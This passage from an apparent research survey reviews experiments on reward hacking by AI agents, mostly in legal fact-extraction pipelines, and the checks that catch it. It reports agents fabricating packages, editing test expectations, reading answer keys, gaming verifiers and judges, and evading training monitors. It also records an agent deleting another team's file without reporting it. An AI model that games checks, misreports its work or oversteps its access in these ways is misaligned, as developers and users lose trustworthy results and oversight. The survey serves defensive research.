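### Inventing missing software

Experiments on setting up software can measure how often agents cheat, because their designers can make honest success impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) gave agents projects that needed a package they could not obtain. In one project, the package was on a private server and the agent had no password. The agents had to get each project's tests to run and pass. They could do so only by writing a fake package or altering the tests, so every pass was evidence of cheating.

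The main tests used SetupX, an existing system for preparing software projects, with the model Qwen3.5-Plus. The agent fabricated the package in all 16 runs when no rule prohibited it. Matter then added two sentences to the prompt that prohibited replacement packages and told the agent to report that setup was impossible. The agent still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. When the same rule appeared only in the project's documentation, the agent fabricated the package in 21 of 24 runs, often without opening the file.

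In the runs without a rule, the agent might have thought it acceptable to write a stand-in for the unavailable package, since programmers often do this during testing. That excuse is weaker for the runs with a rule in the prompt. In one of these, the agent twice recalled the rule and then created the package anyway, describing it as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". An agent in a legal pipeline could likewise delete a fact and call it "immaterial".

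SetupX accepted most of the fabricated setups as successful, even though it includes separate agents that inspect the finished environment for problems. Repo2Run, the other existing system in the study, also accepted most of them, but it checks only whether the tests can be found and loaded.

Matter also modified four real projects. In three, the missing component was available from a public source, and the agent restored it correctly. A test in the fourth required a secret key that was nowhere in the project. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test's expected result to match. The equivalent in a legal pipeline would be inventing a fact and then editing the label.

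Both this agent and GPT-5 in the two-step logic experiment tended to try an honest solution first and invent something after it failed. An agent in a label-gated legal pipeline would be in the same position when accurate facts lead to an outcome that doesn't match the label, as with Mara's request for her taste profile.

Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what would stop the fabrication. Several of the measures came from Gomez's study of reporting tools, described earlier. Each figure is the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent cheated:

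| What the agent had | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and a reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that also bans replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and a reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt that bans replacement packages | 3 | 0 |
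| The strict prompt and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

A reporting tool alone had reduced reward hacking in Gomez's programming tasks, but it made no difference here, and neither model used it when it was the only measure. General policies also had little effect. The best results came from naming the forbidden act and giving the agent a clear way to stop. With the strict prompt alone, Qwen cheated in only three of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept working until it reached the 60-step limit.

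A more neutral task description did not reduce fabrication. In an earlier comparison, Matter asked some agents to make the tests pass and others to report whether the tests passed. With each wording, the agents fabricated the package in all 24 impossible runs.

The strongest measure did not transfer easily to the existing systems. Repo2Run agents got the tests to pass in 15 of 16 runs without it and in all 16 when Matter added it to the existing prompt. They stopped only when Matter also changed how the agent issued commands and replaced the original prompt, which had put more emphasis on passing tests. In SetupX, passes fell from 15 to seven when Matter added the measure, and to zero when the agent could also report problems through a built-in tool call. A legal team therefore cannot assume that an instruction tested in one pipeline will work in another.

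These runs show reward hacking, most clearly where the agent broke a rule it had just repeated. They don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because every project that counted towards these rates was impossible to set up honestly. When Matter included a project the agents could set up honestly, they set it up correctly in every graded run.

### Cheating rates of current models

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the newest. Gray Swan, an AI security company, covers more recent ones in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. Its main page gives rates for several new models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

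| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios are not legal formalization tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is wider than fitting an output to a label, since it includes both tampering with a scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

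The choice of model can affect the rate greatly, even within one company. Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A result for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 may not hold for the model that a pipeline uses today. A legal team also cannot use these rates to predict how many fact lists a given model would falsify.

### What remains unmeasured

None of these experiments measures how often agents alter the facts of a case when they can see a legal label. Each has some of the necessary parts:

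| Experiment | Legal text | Agent knows the required result | How researchers detected false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, directed prompts | No | Yes | A judge model, mainly for wrong answers |
| *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, two steps | No | No | Comparing the steps, then a judge model |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | Running Z3 and analysing errors |
| Ivison and colleagues | No | No | Reading a small number of runs |
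| Matter | No | Yes, the tests must pass | Every pass had to be false |

In the two experiments where the agent knew the required result, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 proved a wrong target in about 4% to 7% of runs, while Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated the missing package in nearly every run without a rule against replacement packages. The models, tasks and prompts all differed. The logic prompts invited the model to reply "Failure" if it found no proof, whereas SetupX's original prompt had no rule against replacement packages. Whether a legal agent would behave more like GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 or more like Qwen3.5-Plus may depend on what the pipeline lets it do when its facts conflict with the label.

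Researchers could measure how labels affect the extracted facts by giving an agent the same cases with a true label, a false label and no label, and comparing each fact list with one a person prepared from the text. They would need to check the lists that lead to the labelled outcome as carefully as those that don't, because a successfully falsified list would also lead to that outcome.

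## What happens when labels and checks become rewards

When developers use a score to train an agent, rewrite its instructions or choose which outputs to keep, the score shapes what the agent produces. Extracted facts can then drift towards the labels even if the agent never tries to match them, because the process favours outputs that happen to match.

### Four routes from a score to the facts

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same prompt. An output with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

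Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight fact lists for Mara's taste-profile request, which is labelled false even though accurate facts return true. Six lists are accurate and score 0, while two leave out a fact by mistake and score 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each incomplete list gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each accurate one about −0.58. Training therefore makes the model more likely to leave facts out, even though its input never includes the label.

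A model without access to the labels can't tailor each list of facts to its case's label, but it can learn when an empty list is likely to match. Suppose 70% of long cases are labelled false, and the model's honest extractions match the label in only 60% of long cases. If an empty list always gives false, the model gets more reward on long cases by returning nothing than by extracting the facts.

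In prompt optimization, a second model, the optimizer, rewrites the extracting model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. The optimizer usually receives past inputs, outputs and scores. For a yes-or-no question, an outcome and its score are enough to determine the label. If leaving out online contracts raises the score, the optimizer could add an instruction to ignore them. The extracting model would then follow that instruction without receiving any labels.

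When an agent retries with feedback, only the output of the current run changes. To exploit the label, the agent must see it or infer it, and on a yes-or-no question "wrong answer" is enough to infer it. Feedback from a judge carries a similar risk. In Wahi's system for improving contract-review prompts, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and keeps the objections to its earlier drafts. A draft that the judge accepts on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at getting the judge's approval. Automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The judge had approved six of these, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

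A label gate filters extracted facts by whether they lead to the labelled outcome, so wrong facts can pass by chance even if no model sees the label. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used labels to filter training data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out the reasoning for each legal question. The model they planned to train then read the question and the reasoning, and made a limited number of attempts at the answer. The reasoning was kept if any attempt was correct. With four attempts at a yes-or-no question, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once 94% of the time, so useless reasoning would usually survive. However, the answers to many of their questions are criminal charges, fines or statutes, which are much harder to guess.

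| Route | What the score changes | Must the extracting model see the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | No, the rewards are enough |
| Prompt optimization | The model's instructions | No, the optimizer can infer it from scores |
| Retrying with feedback | The output of one run | Yes, or feedback that reveals it |
| Filtering | Which outputs survive | No, chance matches are enough |

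If developers train a model on the outputs that pass a filter, as Hu and colleagues did, the model can learn any errors the filter missed.

### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* tested models on 1,000 puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a minimal rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The basic verifier checks only that the rule covers every eastbound train and no westbound one, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

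The researchers exposed these shortcuts by renaming every train and car, keeping colours and other attributes the same, and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the one with new names.

The table shows results for some of the models. The last column adds the shortcuts to the genuine solutions, to show what the basic verifier would report for the 250 hardest puzzles.

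| Model | Shortcuts, of 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles really solved | Hardest puzzles the basic check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% | 1% |

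GPT-5 nano would be the best model on the hardest puzzles by the basic check, although it found almost no rules. More than 90% of all shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computing time to reason. Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. For example, GPT-5 wrote one that looked like a general rule about cars but only listed particular cars by name.

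The paper attributes the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Eight models that apparently had no such training took no shortcuts, though the OpenAI models among them are only presumed not to have had it. Two OLMo-3 models that did have it also took none, so such training does not always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

A training experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, changing only the verifier. With the basic verifier, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by step 500 the gap between them was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment had only one run per verifier and used one kind of puzzle.

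A legal pipeline could use the same test on its rules by changing the names in a case. A rule that refers to Mara by name will fail once she is renamed Lena. But the test can't detect an emptied fact list, which contains no names and so gives the same outcome after the change.

### When withholding an answer pays

A model can also earn more by not answering, if the reward doesn't depend on an answer. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to write text that looked legal. The reward was

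r = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length.

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at three in either direction. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They prompted it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

| Measure | Before training | After training |
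|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a usable answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it did answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. It is unclear whether the model also became worse at law, because it gave only about 35 usable answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

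Sahoo and Shenk prove that withholding an answer is an optimal response to this reward if responses can be just as long and contain just as many citations without an answer as with one. A policy that never answers then earns at least as much as any policy with the same style, and more than one that sometimes answers briefly. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged about 1.0.

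The proof doesn't fully explain the collapse, because a long response with an answer gets the same reward as a long response without one. The length limit probably explains much of the rest. Responses could contain at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward for length kept rising until about 308 words. Average length grew from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. Since the answer came last, the limit could cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk, who trained one model once, can't tell how much of the collapse came from cut-off answers and how much from a learned habit of not committing to an answer.

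They propose adding a reward for correct answers, which would have to be worth about two points for a short correct answer to beat a long response with no answer. They also suggest penalizing a missing answer by at least 0.5, asking for the answer first, and capping the reward for length below the limit. They did not test these changes.

A penalty for missing answers would do little in a closed-world legal pipeline, because the evaluator returns "false" even when the fact list is empty. A reward for correct outcomes would give the model a reason to answer, but it would also bring back the incentive to fit the facts to the label.

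### A reward for genuine citations

Sahoo and Shenk also propose rewarding only citations that exist in a case-law database. Their program extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses, and all 12 passed a check of their form, so such a check couldn't expose invented cases.

Hu and colleagues tried a similar reward on Chinese law, and their model exploited it. They took a Qwen3-8B model they had already trained on legal reasoning and rewarded it for correct final answers and for the share of its statute citations that matched a real provision by name, number and text. The citation reward applied to the model's reasoning, so it checked an intermediate step.

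| Training | Share of citations that are genuine | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute | Score for applying statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 | 0.667 |
| Citation reward throughout | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 | 0.669 |
| Citation reward until it stopped helping | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 | 0.681 |

When the reward stayed in place throughout training, the model repeated genuine citations, which diluted the invented ones. If a response cites two real statutes and one invented one, the share of real citations is 2/3. Citing a real statute nine more times raises it to 11/12. The averages suggest that repetition produced most of the gain. The original model invented about 1.5 citations per response, and the same number among 12.46 citations would give a share of about 88%. Rewarding correct answers throughout training didn't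 prevent this repetition.

In the third row, the researchers regularly tested the model on a separate development set. When the citation reward stopped improving the results, they removed it and went back to the best earlier version of the model. This worked because the development score measured legal performance. If it measured only how often the model matched the labels, the same procedure could keep a reward that helped the model fit facts to labels.

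Rewarding the share of extracted facts that the case text supports would have the same weakness. An agent could state Mara's subscription in five different ways to outweigh one invented fact. Counting each fact once would stop that, but the agent could still list a single supported fact and leave out the rest. The reward would also have to measure how many of the relevant facts the agent found.

### Answer keys and a judge's preferred words

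In Wahi's production systems, some agents scored well by finding the expected answers in saved results from earlier evaluations. They needed no training to do this, because the results were in their workspace and they could open files. On 47 contract cases, they scored 100%, but the same system scored 68.1% without file access. Across six sets of cases, runs that used the saved answers always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

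In another case, an optimizer raised the score without an answer key. A language-model judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain terms. The optimizer rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation contained those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects in contracts. Most of Wahi's test sets were small and each figure comes from a single run, but these two effects are too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

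A person who read the rewritten instructions could have noticed the trick. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tested how often reading instructions would reveal such tricks. It used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as optimizers to write instructions for a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. After each batch of tasks, an optimizer received the inputs, responses and rewards, and proposed new instructions. The system kept a proposal if it raised the average reward on the same batch.

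In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and choosing that answer earned the reward. Instructions that led to frequent hacking usually described the hack in plain words, and did so more consistently than the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When another model deleted the lines describing the hack, hacking fell and performance on the intended task rose.

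The conditions were favourable. In most runs, the optimizer had instructions to look for hacks, because the optimizers otherwise seemed reluctant to suggest them. The model that deleted the lines had information about which hack to remove. All the hacks were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. A few prompts encouraged hacking only indirectly.

Even so, a legal team has a good reason to prefer prompt optimization when it performs well enough. A lawyer can delete an instruction such as "ignore online contracts" from a prompt, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Prompt optimization may score lower, though, since in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning.

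### Formally verified law as a reward

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) argue for training models for legal work against a proof checker instead of a human or model judge. They say that judges' scores are noisy and expensive, and that a capable model learns to satisfy the judge instead of the standard the judge is supposed to apply. A deterministic verifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, and persuasive wording can't change it. Training against proof checkers has already worked well in mathematics.

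In this design, a language model translates a statute into an extended version of Catala, a programming language built around general rules and exceptions. The verifier checks that the program is well formed and gives a result for every input. It also checks that general constraints, such as "the tax is never negative", always hold, by having a solver search for an input that breaks them. A program earns full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples, partial marks if it is well formed but fails the tests, and no marks otherwise.

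Heydari and Leowald conclude that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a sound verifier never rewards what it can't certify. But the verifier, like Lean in the logic experiments, certifies only that results follow from the formal rules. It doesn't certify that the rules match the statute or that the facts match the case.

In the German deadlines example, a wrong program could satisfy the verifier. The verifier proves that no deadline falls before the event that triggers it, and that moving a deadline off a weekend or holiday never makes it earlier. A program that set every deadline to the day of the event would satisfy both constraints. The worked examples would catch that program, but they are labelled cases, so this part of the reward is a label gate that a program could pass by memorising them. The train puzzles are evidence that this can happen even when the verifier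 is deterministic and makes no errors in what it checks.

Heydari and Leowald accept that a verifier can faithfully confirm a wrong rule. To reduce this risk, they would generate many test inputs automatically and print the code beside the statute for lawyers to review. They would also translate each program back into prose and compare it with the source. This last check addresses the problem most directly, but it affects only the size of the reward, while whether the reward is positive depends on the verifier's verdict.

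They also point out that ordinary language models can misread a statute too, and can make calculation errors. This is a good argument for formal rules, but it doesn't show that the reward can't be gamed. A gap that causes occasional errors in normal use can cause many more once training rewards a model for finding it. They have not yet tested the design.

The design offers some protection against empty facts. In an example on the US Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between states, the program must mark each of five factors as "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and add a written justification. The verifier rejects a missing factor, so an agent couldn't submit an empty list. But the agent could still mark every factor "neutral", because the language model judges each factor and the verifier doesn't assess those judgments.

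### Penalizing or dropping flagged outputs

Developers can also keep an imperfect reward and add a monitor that flags hacking during training, then penalize or discard the flagged outputs. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared these options in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B and three tasks. The model could cheat by replacing the tests in a coding task, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis in a medical chat, or inventing details in a biography. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

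They used two kinds of monitor, a language model that read the outputs and a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity). In the coding task, most runs still ended in hacking when simple penalties were based on either monitor. The monitors had been accurate before training, but the model learned to produce hacks that they misjudged. Simulated monitors with random errors worked as well or better, even when they were right only 70% of the time, because the model could find no pattern in their mistakes to exploit.

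Heavier penalties prevented more hacking but also led to more evasion. With the heaviest graded penalty, 40% of runs broke down, and in those runs the model produced only wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs stopped the model from changing its internal activity to fool the probe, though the model still hacked in some runs. With the language-model monitor, dropping flagged outputs was no better than penalizing them.

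Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements for the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier, used a stronger language model as one monitor, and dropped outputs the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. In the medical chat, hacking fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In the biographies, the improved language-model monitor cut the hacking rate by about 86 points compared with no monitor, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. They conclude that no method in any of their experiments fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

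A monitor in a legal pipeline would probably make systematic mistakes too. If it accepted "immaterial" as a reason to leave out a contract, training would favour fact lists that use that excuse. Dropping flagged lists wouldn't solve this, because the monitor wouldn't flag these lists, and they would stay in training and earn the reward.

Easier problems reduced hacking in the coding task even without a monitor. All ten runs ended in hacking when the untrained model could solve about 20% of the problems, compared with six of ten when it could solve about 49%. This is probably because honest work earned a reward more often. In a legal pipeline, the hardest cases are those like Mara's taste profile, where only a wrong fact list can earn the reward. Developers should repair the rule or remove such cases before training.

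## Ways to check extracted facts and rules

A label gate checks only the outcome. Other checks compare the extracted facts with the case text, a second extraction, the facts of a slightly altered case, or a list written by a person. Mara's request for her taste profile is a hard case for all of them. The case is labelled false, but accurate facts satisfy all four conditions of the Article 20 rule, so the agent has submitted an empty list to reach the label.

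### Rejecting empty and vacuous inputs

The easiest check is to count the facts and stop any list that has none. This catches Mara's emptied list, but an agent can get past it by keeping one fact that doesn't change the outcome. It also stops the correct empty list for a complaint about a late parcel, so empty lists should go to a person for review rather than fail automatically.

Engineers who verify chip designs use a more thorough test. *LASA* (2025), a paper on chip security, gives the example of a requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system with no requests satisfies this requirement only vacuously. To detect this, a program replaces one part of the requirement with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part had no effect on it. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers (programs that test a design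 against a formal requirement) do this routinely, while the hand-written gates in agent pipelines have no equivalent.

A legal pipeline could use this idea by adding or removing each proposition in turn and rerunning the evaluator. Any one of these five changes alters the outcome for Mara's accurate list, but none does for the emptied list, because adding one condition still leaves three missing. Of the 32 possible lists for this rule, only six pass the test: the list that returns true and the five that differ from it by one proposition. The test flags the other 26 because no single change alters their outcome. It needs five more runs of the evaluator and no language model. An agent can still pass by deleting exactly one condition, and the test wrongly flags an accurate list for a customer who has no contract and never made a request.

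Rules can be vacuous too. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a collection of algebra problems in the proof language Lean, comes with eleven patterns that a simple program can search for. One is a theorem whose conclusion is "True", which compiles but keeps nothing of the original problem. A similar program for legal rules would look for an ALL rule with no conditions, or for a condition that no case in the dataset meets.

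Contradictory premises need a different test. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and checks whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the premises probably contradict each other. A theorem about the zeros of Fresnel integrals prompted this check. Its translation back into prose had passed as faithful, and only a review of the proof revealed that two of the theorem's assumptions could not both hold. An emptied list of facts would pass this test, since a meaningless conclusion doesn't follow from an empty set of premises, so a pipeline with a logic solver has to test for emptiness separately.

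### Tying each fact to a passage

A pipeline can require a quotation for every fact. A program checks that the quoted words appear in the case, and a model or a person judges whether they support the fact. The judge in *Reasoning without Gold Standards* follows strict rules like this. It rejects any formal statement for which it can't quote a source, even if the statement is true. It also rejects added detail, such as translating "A man sleeps" into a formula about an old man, because the man in the sentence could be young.

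Requiring a supporting quotation for each fact is a good defence against invented facts, but it doesn't protect against deletion, even with a perfect judge. A list passes when every fact in it has a supporting passage, so a list that passes will still pass after facts are removed. If the contract is deleted from Mara's list, the three remaining facts still have good quotations. An empty list also passes, because it contains no facts that need support. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* fails any empty formalization, which would stop the empty list but not the list of three.

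The two kinds of error need two measures. Let G be the set of facts that the text supports and the rule uses. Then

precision = |F ∩ G| / |F| and recall = |F ∩ G| / |G|.

Requiring a supporting passage for each extracted fact tests precision (the share of extracted facts that the source supports) but not recall (the share of the source's relevant facts that were extracted). If an agent deletes the fact about the contract, precision stays at 100% and recall falls to 75%. If it deletes every fact, recall is 0% and precision is 0/0, so a scoring program that treats 0/0 as 100% would give the empty list a perfect precision score.

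A genuine quotation can also support a fact that doesn't address the question. The question about BrightFit, the company that planned to tick its consent box in advance, concerned the planned design, but many of the extracted facts described the existing one. The scenario contains sentences that support those facts, so a judge given only the fact and the quotation would approve them. The judge also needs to be given the question.

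### Asking about every condition

To test for omissions, a designer can make the agent label every proposition at the bottom of the rule tree "stated", "denied" or "not mentioned", and give a supporting quotation whenever it uses one of the first two labels. Only "stated" propositions go into the fact list.

For Article 20, this means five answers per case. The agent can still empty the list, but it has to write "contract or consent: not mentioned" about a text in which Mara pays for a subscription. A second model or a person can check that claim by looking for the subscription, which is much easier than guessing what an empty list left out. An agent can avoid stating facts by overusing "not mentioned", just as it can by marking every factor "neutral", so someone has to check those answers too.

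The form covers only facts for which the rule has a proposition. It has no question about whether Mara provided the data, because the Article 20 rule lacks that condition. A reader can find such gaps by going through the case sentence by sentence and asking whether each could matter under the article. This takes longer and requires some legal knowledge.

### Extracting again without the label

Another check is to run the extraction again without the label and compare the two lists. If the agent emptied Mara's list because of the label, the second list should contain the four missing facts. This is a quicker, case-by-case version of changing the label over many runs. Like that test, it misses an agent that always returns nothing. It also misses any fact that both extractions overlook.

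*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* tested a related safeguard on 100 tax calculations: the system accepted an answer only if two independently written programs produced the same figure. The programs were written without access to labels, so the results show how well agreement filters out ordinary errors. The cost column is an estimate that includes overpaid tax, penalties for underpayment and $270 for each case that the system leaves to someone else.

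| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one program | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3, two that agree | 65 | 9 | 26 | $78 |
| GPT-5, one program | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, two that agree | 31 | 5 | 64 | $180 |
| GPT-4.1, one program | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1, two that agree | 26 | 5 | 69 | $186 |

Requiring agreement with a second program removed wrong answers from every model, but also right ones. For o3 and GPT-5, the extra unanswered cases outweighed the benefit of fewer errors. GPT-4.1 made so many errors that the second program was worth using.

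Comparing answers catches some tax errors because two wrong programs can produce different figures, although o3's programs still agreed on a wrong figure in 9 of the 100 cases. The method would work badly for Article 20, because an empty fact list and one that lacks only the contract both return false and would count as agreement. A legal pipeline with yes-or-no outcomes should compare the fact lists item by item.

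### Changing a fact in the text

If an extraction follows the text, a material change to the text should change the facts. Suppose a customer has asked for portability but has no contract and never gave consent. A test designer then adds a sentence saying that the customer pays for a subscription. An accurate extraction gains a fact and the outcome changes from false to true, but if an agent returns an empty list both times, the outcome stays false.

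If the designer removes the subscription from Mara's case, the correct outcome becomes false and an empty list of facts passes. At least some of the edits must therefore make the outcome true. The agent must also not see the old label with the new text, or the test can't separate the label's influence from the text's.

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a large set of such tests for Chinese criminal law. In one type of edit, the suspect surrenders voluntarily, which makes an additional article of the criminal code relevant. Other edits, such as adding an invented authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, should change nothing. The researchers compared GPT-5.2 on its own with LexGuard, their system built on the same model, which combines agents with a logic solver.

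| Test | GPT-5.2 | LexGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant change: score for the new set of statutes | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Relevant change: exactly the right statutes | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Irrelevant change: prediction stays the same | 6% | 26% |
| Irrelevant change: right answers that become wrong | 56% | 50% |

LexGuard did better on every row, but its predictions still changed in about three quarters of the cases where they should have stayed the same. The irrelevant edits were deliberate attacks, so ordinary rewording would probably change fewer predictions. Still, a legal team can't treat one unexpected change as proof that an agent is fitting facts to labels. It should first run the unedited text several times to see how much the extracted facts vary between runs.

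The scores measure which statutes the system named, not which facts it extracted. A pipeline that saves its fact lists can run a better test by checking that each edit changes the fact it targeted and no others. This also catches an agent that deletes a single condition, which may not show in the outcome. Each edit requires another extraction and time from someone who knows which changes matter in law.

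### Extracting for both sides

Courts deal with one-sided accounts by hearing the other side, and a pipeline can imitate this. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, L4L, in which two agents read the same criminal case. One is told to "maximise conviction" and the other to "maximise acquittal". Each fact carries a tag naming the agent that supplied it, so a reviewer can trace a conflict. LexGuard keeps the two roles and also links each fact to a passage.

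For Mara's request, one agent would look for facts that support the right and the other for facts that defeat it. The first has an incentive to list the subscription, so the comparison would expose the emptied list. The method is weakest on facts that seem unhelpful to both sides. Both agents also have an incentive to exaggerate, which makes the passage requirement more important.

The evidence that two sides improve recall is mixed. When Chen and colleagues removed the module with the two opposing agents from LexGuard, recall fell from 77.0% to 65.5% for specific criminal provisions and from 46.1% to 39.9% for general provisions. But GPT-5.2 alone reached 75.0% and 47.7%. The opposing agents seem mostly to recover provisions that the rest of the system would filter out. These figures again concern statutes, so they are weak evidence of how many facts a second side would recover.

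Two opposed agents can also share a mistake. In the worked example for L4L, the case summary says the defendant handed over 10 grams of MDMA, but both agents record 6.0 grams. Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference, though the full judgment may give a lower net weight. If 6.0 grams is wrong, the outcome would not reveal the error, because both amounts fall below the relevant threshold of 20 grams. Comparing the recorded amount with a quoted passage would at least expose the discrepancy.

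L4L's developers test its formal rules on cases with known outcomes and repair them when the solver's results differ too much from the labels. They don't adjust the extracted facts this way. Someone should compare each repaired rule with the statute again, because a repair can bring the results closer to the labels and still misstate the law.

LexGuard needs about ten model calls and 107 seconds per case, at an average cost of eight cents. This is cheap compared with a lawyer's time, but slow for a pipeline that handles many thousands of cases.

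### Scoring against facts that people wrote

The most direct check is to compare the agent's list with one that a person prepared from the text without seeing the label. This measures both precision and recall, and it catches the deletion of any item the person included. Mara's emptied list, for example, has a recall of zero.

It is also the most expensive check, so most teams can run it only on a sample. If a share p of all lists is faulty, a random sample of n cases contains at least one faulty list with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 10% of lists are faulty, a sample of 30 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one. At 2%, the chance is only 45%, and the team would need about 150 cases to reach 95%. The sample must include cases where the outcome matched the label, because successful manipulation produces a match.

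DeonticBench shows how a label gate and a human check can work together. As described earlier, a program had two chances to run cleanly and print the recorded answer, and a second failure removed the case. Dou and colleagues also gave a random subset of an initial batch to human experts, who had a checklist:

- the rules contain every legally relevant condition;
- the facts match the case and do not leak the label;
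- the program runs without errors or warnings;
- its answer agrees with the label.

The model rewrote programs that failed, and the approved ones became examples for generating the rest. Of the listed items, the second would catch an emptied fact list, but experts applied it only to the sample. For most of the 6,232 tasks, the evidence that the reference program has the right facts is that it runs and gives the right answer, and that the model had approved examples to learn from.

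This matters because the reference programs then serve as a standard for judging other models. Dou and colleagues compared them with programs by GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 that failed on hard cases. Wrong facts accounted for 42% to 52% of the errors in tax calculations and for none in housing law, where more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. A team with a limited budget could use such a breakdown to decide whether to pay people to annotate facts or to review rules. However, if a reference program contains a wrong fact, the comparison will count another model's correct fact as an error.

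Human-written formalizations can be questionable too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited formal specifications of programming tasks, including the human-written reference specifications. In one task, the reference relied on an unusual but defensible reading of the instructions. Legal texts leave at least as much room for interpretation, so a disagreement with the reference list should prompt a second reading rather than automatically count as an error.

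### Translating a rule there and back

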